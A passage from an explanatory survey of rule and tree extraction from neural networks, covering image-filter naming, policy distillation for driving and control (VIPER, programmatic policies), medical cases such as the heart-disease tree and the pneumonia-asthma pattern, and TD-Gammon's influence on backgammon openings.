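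Each selected feature becomes a true-or-false condition, with a separate threshold for each class. But these conditions don't form a rule set that can classify images. They reproduce the network's answer only if all the other features are set to zero, whereas an abductive explanation guarantees that answer whatever values the other inputs take.

### Names are easier to assign than to test

Townsend and colleagues named the filters by eye and did not test the names. They hesitantly called one filter "grey", and they called another "TreesMisc" because they couldn't tell what its images had in common.

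Padalkar and colleagues checked their automatic names by hand. For test images that the rules classified correctly, they looked at the part of the image where a true filter was active and counted the name as right if any object in it was visible there, so longer names scored better. They did not check filters that were false, so the check provides no evidence that a filter called "bed" is false only when there is no bed, which the condition "not bed" requires.

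One of the rule sets from 2023 uses 13 filters to distinguish kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms, and eight of them are named "cabinet". Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the first rule as "a kitchen has cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink". But the actual rule allows a bed if the second "cabinet" filter is true, and the countertop combination if the fifth or sixth is. Because these filters share a name, a reader can't tell what they detect that the first one doesn't.

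In the same paper, Padalkar and colleagues tested the filter names on a new task. They took filters named "sand" and "water" from a network that had never learned to recognise beaches, and wrote the rule "beach if sand and water". The rule accepted 690 of 1,000 beach pictures. They did not test it on any other pictures, so the number of false alarms is unknown, and a rule that always answered "beach" would have accepted all 1,000.

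High accuracy doesn't confirm the names either. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) points out that models combining networks with logic often predict well even though their conditions mix unrelated concepts. In Padalkar and Gupta's transformer, two of the three units in a 99 percent accurate rule set responded to mixed features. They acknowledge that some names are misleading. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) starts from words instead, using a model that handles both images and text to list visible concepts and build rules from them. This avoids naming filters, but the rules don't describe a trained classifier.

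Geng and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They blurred part of an image and checked whether the feature switched off. If it did, the feature depended on that region, or possibly reacted to the blur itself. Blurring doesn't test the feature's name, which still came from looking at many examples. One feature in ResNet-50 responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, so naming it after only one of them would be misleading.

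In a study with 465 participants, they also tested whether the highlighted regions help people predict a network's answers. When the network had to distinguish huskies from wolves, people who had seen the explanations predicted its answers on new images with 91 percent accuracy by the last session, compared with 70 percent for people who had seen none. When it had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, people who had seen any of the four kinds of explanation predicted no better than people who had seen none.

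## Robot navigation and control: turning a policy into a tree or program

A network that steers a car has learned a policy, a mapping from the situation an agent observes to the action it takes. Each action changes the car's position and therefore what the network observes next, whereas a digit recogniser's answer has no effect on the next image it receives. Researchers usually measure an extracted tree's fidelity in situations recorded while the network was in control, which doesn't show what happens when the tree takes over.

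### How small disagreements add up

Suppose an engineer records a network driving along the middle of a road and trains a tree on the recording. At some point the tree steers slightly wrong, and the car moves off centre. The recording has few examples of that position because the network rarely drove there, so the tree is more likely to make another mistake. The car can then drift even further from the recorded states, even if the tree agreed with the network on 90 or 99 percent of them.

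The harm a mistake does depends on whether the tree can recover from it. If a tree picks a wrong action at 1 percent of steps and each mistake wastes one step, a 100-step run loses one step on average. If the first mistake instead puts the car in a ditch and ends the run, the tree completes an average of only 63 steps out of 100, or 86 out of 200. Doubling the length of the run therefore roughly triples the loss, from 37 steps to 114.

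### The elevator dispatcher

In his 1996 thesis, Craven extracted a tree from the policy of a neural network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. Crites and Barto had trained the network by Q-learning for 60,000 hours of simulated time to keep passengers' squared waiting times low, without intending to extract rules from it. The network had 47 input units, 20 hidden units and two outputs, which estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it. It did better than the best hand-designed dispatching methods.

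Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours of purely downward traffic and recorded 16,623 decisions. From these, Trepan produced a tree with four internal nodes and 14 conditions. In later recordings, the tree agreed with the network on 89.4 percent of decisions in downward traffic. It agreed on 90.8 percent in mixed traffic and 91.9 percent when the mix had twice as much upward traffic, although it had not learned from either pattern.

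The tree and the network disagreed mostly in states where the network assigned stopping and continuing about equal value. When it assigned one action a clearly higher value, the tree nearly always chose that action. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for states where the two values were close.

A wrong choice between two nearly equal actions does little harm, so the tree may be a better dispatcher than one would expect from its 90 percent agreement with the network. But Craven reported only how often the tree agreed with the network, not how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the elevators. All the test states came from the network's runs, and a tree in control would send the cars to different places and face different decisions. He also did not report how often the network chose each action, so it is unclear how much better the tree did than a rule that always picks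 the more common action.

### VIPER: learning from the tree's own mistakes

The remedy for drift is to let the tree act during extraction and record the action the network would take in each state the tree reaches. Ross and colleagues used this idea earlier in DAgger, an algorithm for imitating an expert. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapted it to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER.

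1. **Record the network.** Let the network control the system for several runs, and store each state with the action it chose.
2. **Weight the states.** Draw a training sample from the store in which states where a mistake could be costly appear more often.
3. **Train a tree.** Use an ordinary tree-learning program on this sample.
4. **Let the tree act.** Run the system under the tree's control. For every state it reaches, ask the network which action it would have taken, and add the answer to the store.
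5. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, return the tree that performed best in testing.

If the tree drifts towards the edge of the road, step 4 collects the network's advice for exactly those positions. The weight of a state s in step 2 is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward if action a comes first and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. In a game of Pong with the ball far away, the three actions might be worth 10, 9.9 and 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. With the ball about to pass the paddle, they might be worth 10, 2 and 1, so the weight is 9 and the state appears 90 times as often in the sample.

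The formula can give a state too much weight. If its actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 1, the weight is again 9, although choosing the second-best action instead of the best would lose only 0.1 in value.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why agreement with the best policy can mislead as the sole measure of another policy. In a version with illustrative numbers, a prize of 30 lies below a trapdoor near the left end, and a prize of 29.5 is at the right end. The best policy walks left and drops through the trapdoor. A policy that always walks left agrees with it at every step but one, yet misses the trapdoor and gets nothing, while a policy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step and gets 29.5.

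VIPER works however the network was trained. It needs a value for each action, and if the network gives only action probabilities, it uses their logarithms instead. It also needs an environment where the unfinished trees can act, which for a car or a building full of passengers is normally a simulator.

### What the trees achieved

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and two standard control tasks. The control tasks were cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and half-cheetah, where a simulated robot has to run. The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible.

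| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. Without it, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

The paper reports these scores but gives no fidelity figures. Two policies can win every point at Pong while moving the paddle differently, so a perfect score shows that the tree can replace the network but not that it describes the network's choices. The Pong network also worked from screen images, while the tree received a few measured quantities, such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree leaves out how the network found the ball.

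### What the proofs cover

The main purpose of VIPER was to produce policies that a computer can check. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to determine whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen could ever fail to return there. The solver found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, even though the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games.

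They fixed the fault by adding one test at the top of the tree and, separately, by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so extraction had introduced it. Nobody knows whether the network has other faults, and the proof for the repaired tree doesn't show whether it does.

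The remaining proofs are more limited. The cart-pole proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the controller always brings the cart and pole back to rest at the target. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so they extracted a new tree from a conventional controller and proved that this tree is stable near the upright position.

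The Atari Pong test had no model of the game's physics, so it measured how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. This took under three seconds for each of five positions. On a comparable neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Trees too large to read

A tree that a solver can check quickly may still be too large for a person to understand. The Atari Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves, while the largest trees Piltaver and colleagues showed to people had 11 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can look up the rule behind any single action of such a tree but can't work out its behavior themselves. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov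 Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

Trees in recent work are still large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent in a group gets its own tree over 50 named features. Trees limited to 15 levels have about 1,800 tests each, and those limited to 20 levels have about 4,200. The most common test, on the distance to the nearest target, makes up 18 percent of the total. This hints at what matters to the agents but doesn't show what an agent will do at a given distance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead cuts branches from a finished tree step by step and merges what becomes redundant.

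Small trees are sometimes enough to preserve a network's success rate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a tree of limited depth kept the 100 percent success rate of the control network it came from. The paper also examines the motion the tree produces, because a tree with one fixed action per leaf has only a few settings and may switch rapidly between them where the network would adjust smoothly.

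### Short programs for a racing car

A program can calculate its action from a formula, so it doesn't need a separate leaf for every setting. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted programs from a network that drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The network used readings from 29 sensors to set the acceleration and steering.

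Someone first has to write a "sketch", a grammar that limits what the program may look like. Here it allowed if-then choices between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. The search starts from the best-driving of several programs that imitate the network. This program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken at each point. The search then tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their constants and picks the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the states collected so far. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

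One program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed (RPM) and the car's position across the track, where 0 is the centre:

target = 0.44 if the position is between −0.001 and 0.001, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)

When the car is in the exact centre with a steady RPM of 0.42, the error is 0.02 and the result is 0.0794 + 0.001 + 0, or about 0.08, so the car speeds up. Anywhere else, the same RPM gives −0.08 and the car slows down. An engineer can see at once that the program holds the engine near a fixed speed and that the centre condition is too narrow to apply often.

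Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the lap times:

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Extracted program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without "if" | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network's help | 2:07 | no lap |
| Program trained only on the network's own laps | no lap | no lap |
| Program found without a sketch | no lap | no lap |

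The fifth row is direct evidence of drift. When the search did not use the network's outputs for the states that the programs themselves reached, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

The program was more readable than the network but 13 percent slower on the easier track and 45 percent slower on the harder one. Its steering varied only about a quarter as much as the network's, and it completed all four tracks that were new to both, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is if the program replaces the network. But an engineer who used the program to predict how the network would perform on a new track would be misled.

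The better results on new tracks may have little to do with using a program. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove slowly, so they halved the reward for speed along the track and trained new networks. Of 30 networks, 13 learned the easier track, and about 70 to 75 percent of those also completed each of its two test tracks. Only 4 of 15 learned the harder track, but all four completed both of its test tracks, with faster average laps than the program's. Networks trained with less reward for speed can therefore generalise too, although the training often fails.

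Verma and colleagues also proved some properties of their programs. One is that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Another is that the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03, which they admit is not very useful because the simulator already restricts it to a narrower range.

Rajabpour and colleagues also describe a 2019 successor, PROPEL, which is a form of special training because it keeps the network close to what a program can express while the network learns.

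### What ALVINN's hidden units detected

All of these trees and programs use named measurements. ALVINN, the van-steering network, received only images, so researchers studied its hidden units instead. Pomerleau found that these units detected whole roads or single edges, depending on the training images.

He later reduced the hidden layer from 29 units to 5 and found that the network still drove accurately in a variety of situations, which he attributed to its distributed representation. The smaller network is not necessarily easier to turn into rules. Five on-off units would have only 32 combinations, barely enough for that version's 30 steering directions, so the exact activation levels probably matter.

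Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*, proposed studying such units by their sensitivity, or how strongly they react to changes. For a logistic unit with activation h that takes its input directly from the pixels, a small change in pixel i changes the activation by

h(1 − h)wᵢ

times the size of the change. With a weight of 0.4, the factor is 0.1 when h is 0.5 but only 0.004 when h is 0.99, because the unit is then almost fully on. A map of these values shows which parts of the image affect a unit. A rule would also have to state how bright those parts must be and which steering direction follows.

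### Driving and robot networks in 2026

Current driving networks have many more layers between the camera and the steering. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two of them, GTRS and iPAD, after training. Each network scores many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the best. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the scoring step. The version they chose for GTRS had 256 features, 64 of which were active for each path.

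They named the features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. Several responded to a car ahead, and their responses differed with its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. To find out what a feature does, they replaced its value with its average and measured how much each part of the path's score changed.

One of the "car ahead" features affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network has learned to associate a close car in front with traffic lights, because cars queue at them. This shortcut could fail at an empty junction. They also found that removing iPAD's rear camera image left the features unchanged, so the network apparently does not use what is behind the car.

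Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to harm several parts of the GTRS score. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original network without the autoencoder. The car stayed within the drivable area more often (0.875, up from 0.746) and caused fewer collisions, but it made less progress (0.538, down from 0.638).

Switching off the three features is a useful repair, but it explains little. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the features respond to, and they report no comparison with switching off three features at random. The traffic-light score was already 0.999 and barely changed, so the experiment doesn't test the suspected shortcut. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the activations, but inserting it still lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.496.

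Researchers are applying the same technique to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies a policy that receives a camera image and an instruction in words. To test whether the policy uses a feature, the paper fixes that feature at a high value while the policy runs. Like the interventions on speech recognisers, this can show that a feature influences the output, but not which inputs normally activate it.

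### From camera images to named quantities

A tree needs conditions such as "the car ahead is less than 10 metres away", but a camera image doesn't contain that distance as a number. One solution is to have another network first find the objects in the image and measure them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* lists several systems that do this for video games. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* proposes a similar division for cars, in which a network interprets the scene and an extracted tree plans the path, so that an auditor can check why a car braked or swerved.

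The tree would then explain only the decisions that follow from the measurements. If the first network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car won't brake, even if the tree's rule about braking for pedestrians is correct.

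## Medical diagnosis: checking what a network has learned about patients

A decision tree can often use the measurements in a medical record directly, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and exercise-test result, whereas a driving network's camera images must first be converted into distances. Doctors use these medical measurements every day, so they can compare an extracted rule with what they know about the disease.

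A network can learn a pattern that is true of a hospital's records but dangerous as medical advice. High accuracy on test records won't reveal the problem if those records come from the same hospital and contain the same pattern.

### A tree for heart disease

The smallest data set in Craven's thesis describes 303 patients from Cleveland, with 13 features each. The task is to decide whether a patient has heart disease. Craven split the patients into ten groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. The networks varied widely in size, averaging 267 weights and biases with a standard deviation of 253. Trepan then built trees from the networks' answers.

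| Method | Accuracy | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 84.5% | – | – |
| Trepan | 83.2% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Direct m-of-n trees | 76.2% | 13.0 | 37.2 |
| C4.5 | 74.6% | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The networks were right about roughly 256 of the 303 patients, Trepan's trees about 252 and C4.5's trees about 226. Trepan's fidelity was 96.0 percent, meaning its trees and the networks disagreed on about 12 patients. Since there were only two possible answers, one of them had to be right in each disagreement, and it was the network for about eight patients and the tree for about four. A model as accurate as C4.5's trees, but with mistakes unrelated to the networks', would agree with the networks on only 67 percent of patients, so Trepan's trees captured much of what the networks did.

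Trepan's lead over both direct methods was statistically significant, but the networks' lead over Trepan was not. A sample of 303 patients is very small, however. Each test group had about 30, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Even the overall figure of 84.5 percent has a margin of error of about four points. The experiment also can't show how the networks or trees would do on patients from another hospital.

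The thesis prints one tree, which has seven tests. The first gives the answer "okay" if the patient meets at least four of these ten conditions:

- the chest pain is typical angina
- the chest pain is non-anginal, meaning unlike the pain that heart disease causes
- at peak exercise, a part of the heart trace called the ST segment slopes upwards
- the ST segment slopes downwards
- exercise does not bring on angina
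- the patient is female
- fasting blood sugar is above 120 mg/dl
- the resting electrocardiogram is normal
- fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray, colours none of the major blood vessels
- the exercise test is normal

Patients who meet three or fewer go through up to six more tests:

1. If the exercise test is abnormal, the answer is "disease".
2. Otherwise, if fluoroscopy colours at least one vessel, the answer is "disease".
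3. Otherwise, if the resting electrocardiogram does not show hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), the answer is "okay".
4. Otherwise, if the ST segment slopes upwards, the answer is "okay".
5. Otherwise, if exercise does not bring on angina, the answer is "okay".
6. Otherwise, the answer is "disease" for patients whose chest-pain type is "asymptomatic" and "okay" for the rest.

One example is a man in the "asymptomatic" category with hypertrophy, a flat ST segment, angina on exercise and normal blood sugar. His exercise test is normal, and fluoroscopy colours no vessels. He meets only the last two of the ten conditions, goes through all six further tests and gets the answer "disease". Without the angina on exercise, he would meet three conditions, and the fifth test would give "okay".

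A doctor would probably object to parts of this tree. It counts typical angina and high fasting blood sugar towards "okay", although typical angina is the classic symptom of coronary heart disease and high fasting blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, which raises the risk. The first test can also override strong evidence of disease. A woman with non-anginal pain, an upward-sloping ST segment and no angina on exercise already meets four of its conditions, so the tree classifies her as "okay" even if her exercise test is abnormal and fluoroscopy colours three vessels.

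The angina condition may reflect how these patients entered the data. Doctors had referred them for an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. If patients without chest pain were referred only when something else looked seriously wrong, typical angina could go with *less* disease in these records, though not in the general population. With so few patients, the condition could also be due to chance.

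The blood-sugar condition may also come from Trepan's search rather than the network. Someone could test this by changing blood sugar from normal to high in each patient's record and seeing whether the network's estimate of disease falls. The thesis explains what the features mean but gives no medical commentary on the tree.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Researchers discovered the best-known example of a misleading pattern in medical records by using a readable model. In 1987, pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and cost over $3 billion to treat, according to Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They were part of a project to identify patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and be more comfortable.

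Cooper and colleagues had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was a network with 63 inputs, 8 hidden units and one output for the risk of death, trained by ordinary backpropagation. Another learned if-then rules directly from the records, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient dies".

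*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner, run on one of the project's data sets, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who had worked on the project, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this at the next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that they usually admitted these patients to hospital at once, often straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Caruana's slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

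The rule therefore predicted outcomes correctly for patients who receive the usual care. But using it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model with this pattern is suitable for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

The project's researchers had warned about the underlying problem in two papers, though neither paper reports the asthma rule. Because all the records came from hospital patients, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) stated the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A trial that randomly sent patients home or to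 hospital would test the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out that such a trial would be unethical.

The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, so a network might wrongly learn that pregnancy makes it safe to stay at home.

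The team instead chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a risk. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on the 14,199 records. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

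### How much accuracy the project gave up

Safety required a large sacrifice in accuracy on only one of the project's data sets, though people often cite the case without that qualification. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On that data set, the network's AUC was 0.86 and logistic regression's was 0.77. On the 14,199 records, they put the network's lead at only about 0.02.

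Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the actual decision. They asked each model to pick out the safest 10, 20 or up to 60 percent of patients, and counted how many of those patients had died. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. On average, a study would need about 450,000 patients to reliably detect a difference between logistic regression and one of the other models. Choosing logistic regression may therefore have sacrificed almost no accuracy on these records.

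*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later study by the same group with Cooper as corresponding author, argues for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance, so the group did not treat small gains as unimportant.

The project also shows why accuracy can be the wrong measure for a medical model. The doctors wanted at most about 1 percent of the patients whom a model called "low risk" to die. Ambrosino and colleagues trained the rule learner several times, each time giving a higher cost to calling a patient low risk who then died:

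| Cost of a wrong "low risk" compared with a wrong "high risk" | Accuracy | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 89.9% | 98.9% | 9.8% |
| 10 times | 73.6% | 67.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 times | 44.6% | 34.9% | 1.0% |

The last model is wrong about more than half of the patients, but is the only one of the three the doctors could have considered using.

Fidelity has the same weakness. If a network calls 99 percent of patients low risk, the rule "every patient is low risk" has a fidelity of 99 percent and explains nothing. Anyone who extracts rules from such a network should therefore measure fidelity at the risk level below which doctors would send patients home.

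### What extraction could have revealed

Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, since the rule learner had. In his slides, Caruana writes "probably". Both statements are inferred from what the rule learner had learned, not from a test of the networks.

Someone could have tested the network directly by taking the patients without asthma, changing that input to "yes", and checking whether the network's estimate of risk fell. The test would also have to add one to each patient's number of diseases, which is also an input. This is easy because it only requires running the network, but somebody has to suspect asthma first. The rule learner was useful because it produced the rule before anyone had asked about asthma.

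Extracting a tree from the whole network might have uncovered the pattern without such a suspicion, but it could also have missed it, because Trepan chooses tests that separate many cases at once. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have asthma, and that asthma changes the network's answer for one in ten of them. A tree without a test for asthma would lose only half a percentage point of fidelity. Even a tree with 96 percent fidelity, like those for heart disease, could miss eight patterns of this size.

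Unrealistic queries would have caused trouble here, as they did for telephone faults. The network received 17 measurements twice, once as a number and once as a category, so Trepan could generate a patient with a heart rate of 130 who was also in the category for rates above 150. The thousands of real records would have made better queries.

Rule extraction could have shown the doctors that asthma seemed to lower the risk, but it could not have explained why. The doctors attributed the pattern to intensive care, which no rule about the network's inputs could mention because it was not among the 46 variables in the records.

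### A curve for every input

A description that includes every input is less likely to hide an effect like that of asthma. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, extracted such descriptions from ordinarily trained networks, including one for the pneumonia data. They approximate the network's output F(x) by a sum of curves:

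F(x) ≈ h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Each curve shows how one input raises or lowers the output. Tan and colleagues run training records through the network and adjust all the curves to minimise the average squared difference between the curves' sum and the network's output. Like Trepan, the method needs only the network's outputs. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the curve has only two values. If the value for "yes" is lower, the network on average treats asthma as protective.

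Tan and colleagues checked their method by training one network on exact values of blood oxygen and breathing rate, and another on the same values grouped into ranges by medical experts. The second network can't distinguish values within a range, so its true curve has steps. The extracted curves showed steps in the right places, although the method had received only the exact values. This is better evidence than judging whether the curves look plausible, because they knew in advance which values the network could distinguish.

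For the pneumonia data, the network's output is the logarithm of the odds of death. The curves differed from that output by about 0.35 (the root of the average squared difference), compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for three other explanation methods. For a patient with a predicted risk of 1 percent, an error of 0.35 would change the estimate to about 0.7 or 1.4 percent. That may be accurate enough for understanding the network, but the error matters when doctors want the risk to stay below 1 percent.

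The curves also average over interactions between inputs. If asthma lowered the network's predicted risk for young patients and raised it for old ones, the two effects could cancel and leave the curve for asthma nearly flat. Terms for pairs of inputs can show these interactions, but they are harder to read.

The extracted curves predicted death with an AUC of 0.822. The additive model without pairwise terms that Caruana and colleagues trained directly on the same records scored 0.854, though perhaps on a different set of test patients. This supports people such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who would train a readable model from the start. But training a readable model doesn't help a hospital check a network it already uses.

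A doctor may only need to understand the network's answer for one patient. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, describes LIME, a method that fits a simple model near a single case. For a patient x\*, it looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term is the squared difference between the network f and the linear model g on artificial cases, with π giving more weight to cases close to x\*. The second term discourages overfitting. If the patient has asthma and the network treats asthma as protective, g should give asthma a negative weight. But a doctor who looks only at explanations for patients without asthma could easily miss the pattern.

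### Breast cancer, diabetes and trauma

Many other medical studies of rule extraction change the network first, so the rules may be useful for diagnosis but don't show what the network learned in ordinary training. Setiono extracted short, accurate rules for breast cancer from networks that he had pruned to a few connections. Hayashi has applied a related procedure, Re-RX, to diabetes data. Re-RX prunes the network, extracts rules, and repeats the process on cases where the rules do poorly.

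ECLAIRE extracts rules from networks trained in the ordinary way. Its inventors tested it on several tasks, including breast cancer prognosis, and reported that its rules were more accurate and easier to read than those from earlier extraction methods. They compared extraction methods with each other, so their results don't show whether a doctor would find the rules useful.

Some medical researchers have decided against extraction. *A comparative analysis of multi-level computer-assisted decision making systems for traumatic injuries* argues that extracted rules only approximate a network and "cannot truly represent" it. Because transparency is important in medicine, the study used C4.5 and a similar program, CART, to learn trees directly from patient data. This is a reasonable choice for a new system, but the objection doesn't rule out all extraction, because an approximate rule can still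 help someone find a fault, which a direct test on the network can then confirm.

### Have rules changed medical decisions?

In the pneumonia project, a readable rule helped persuade the team not to try the neural network on patients, but a different program had learned that rule from the records. The heart-disease tree and the pneumonia curves did come from networks, but Craven evaluated the tree, and Tan and colleagues the curves, by computer rather than by giving them to doctors to use. As of 2026, it is unclear whether any doctor has treated a patient differently because of rules extracted from an ordinarily trained network.

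Rules based on filters would have the same naming problem for scans as they do for photographs. For example, a radiologist would have to confirm that a filter named "fluid" doesn't also respond to something harmless.

There is better evidence that readable trees in general can affect what doctors conclude. *A decision tree for predicting the causative pathogens of community-acquired pneumonia* tests a tree that helps doctors work out from a CT scan which microbe has caused a patient's pneumonia. The study measures how well people do with the tree, not how well a tree describes a network. These are the shares of cases in which the participants' first choice was correct:

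| Microbe | Students and residents, without the tree | With the tree | Radiologists, without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* | 26.8% | 86.6% | 52.7% | 95.5% |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | 5.6% | 65.3% | 22.2% | 76.4% |
| *Chlamydophila pneumoniae* | 7.1% | 44.6% | 12.5% | 60.7% |

Both groups improved greatly on these microbes. But the students and residents correctly identified *Legionella pneumophila*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, 37.5 percent of the time without the tree and never with it. They also stopped recognising two other microbes that they had occasionally identified without the tree. The most likely reason is that the tree seldom or never gives these answers, so people who follow it don't consider them. An extracted tree could have the same effect. Trepan's tree for English word stress had no leaf for secondary stress, and a diagnostic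 tree could also lack one for a rare disease, even if the network sometimes recognises it.

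## Backgammon, chess and Go: learning from networks that play better than people

Board games are a good place to look for patterns that a network has learned and experts have not noticed. Some networks play as well as the best people or better, so they may have learned such patterns. Players can test a suggested pattern by using it, which takes only a few games in backgammon, whereas checking an unexpected rule about patients can take years and put lives at risk.

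In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) add that chess has a rating system that measures strength and a long written history that gives a fair idea of what people already know. Their best-known example of machine knowledge is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

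A program can also win by calculating further ahead than people can, and then it may have little to teach them. The dice in backgammon limit this advantage. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so looking one turn further ahead means considering roughly 400 times as many positions. A strong backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

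### How TD-Gammon changed the opening

The self-taught backgammon network that Thrun cited grew into TD-Gammon, whose later versions also used some hand-designed features. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, considered its positional judgment far better than his own, though he said he was still better in some technical areas.

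For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to "slot", which means moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent can hit this lone checker and send it back to the start, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to "split" the two checkers furthest from home, by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

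In 1992, Robertie published an article that compared the two plays using a TD-Gammon rollout, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The rollout favoured splitting. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and by 1995 nearly all experts were splitting.

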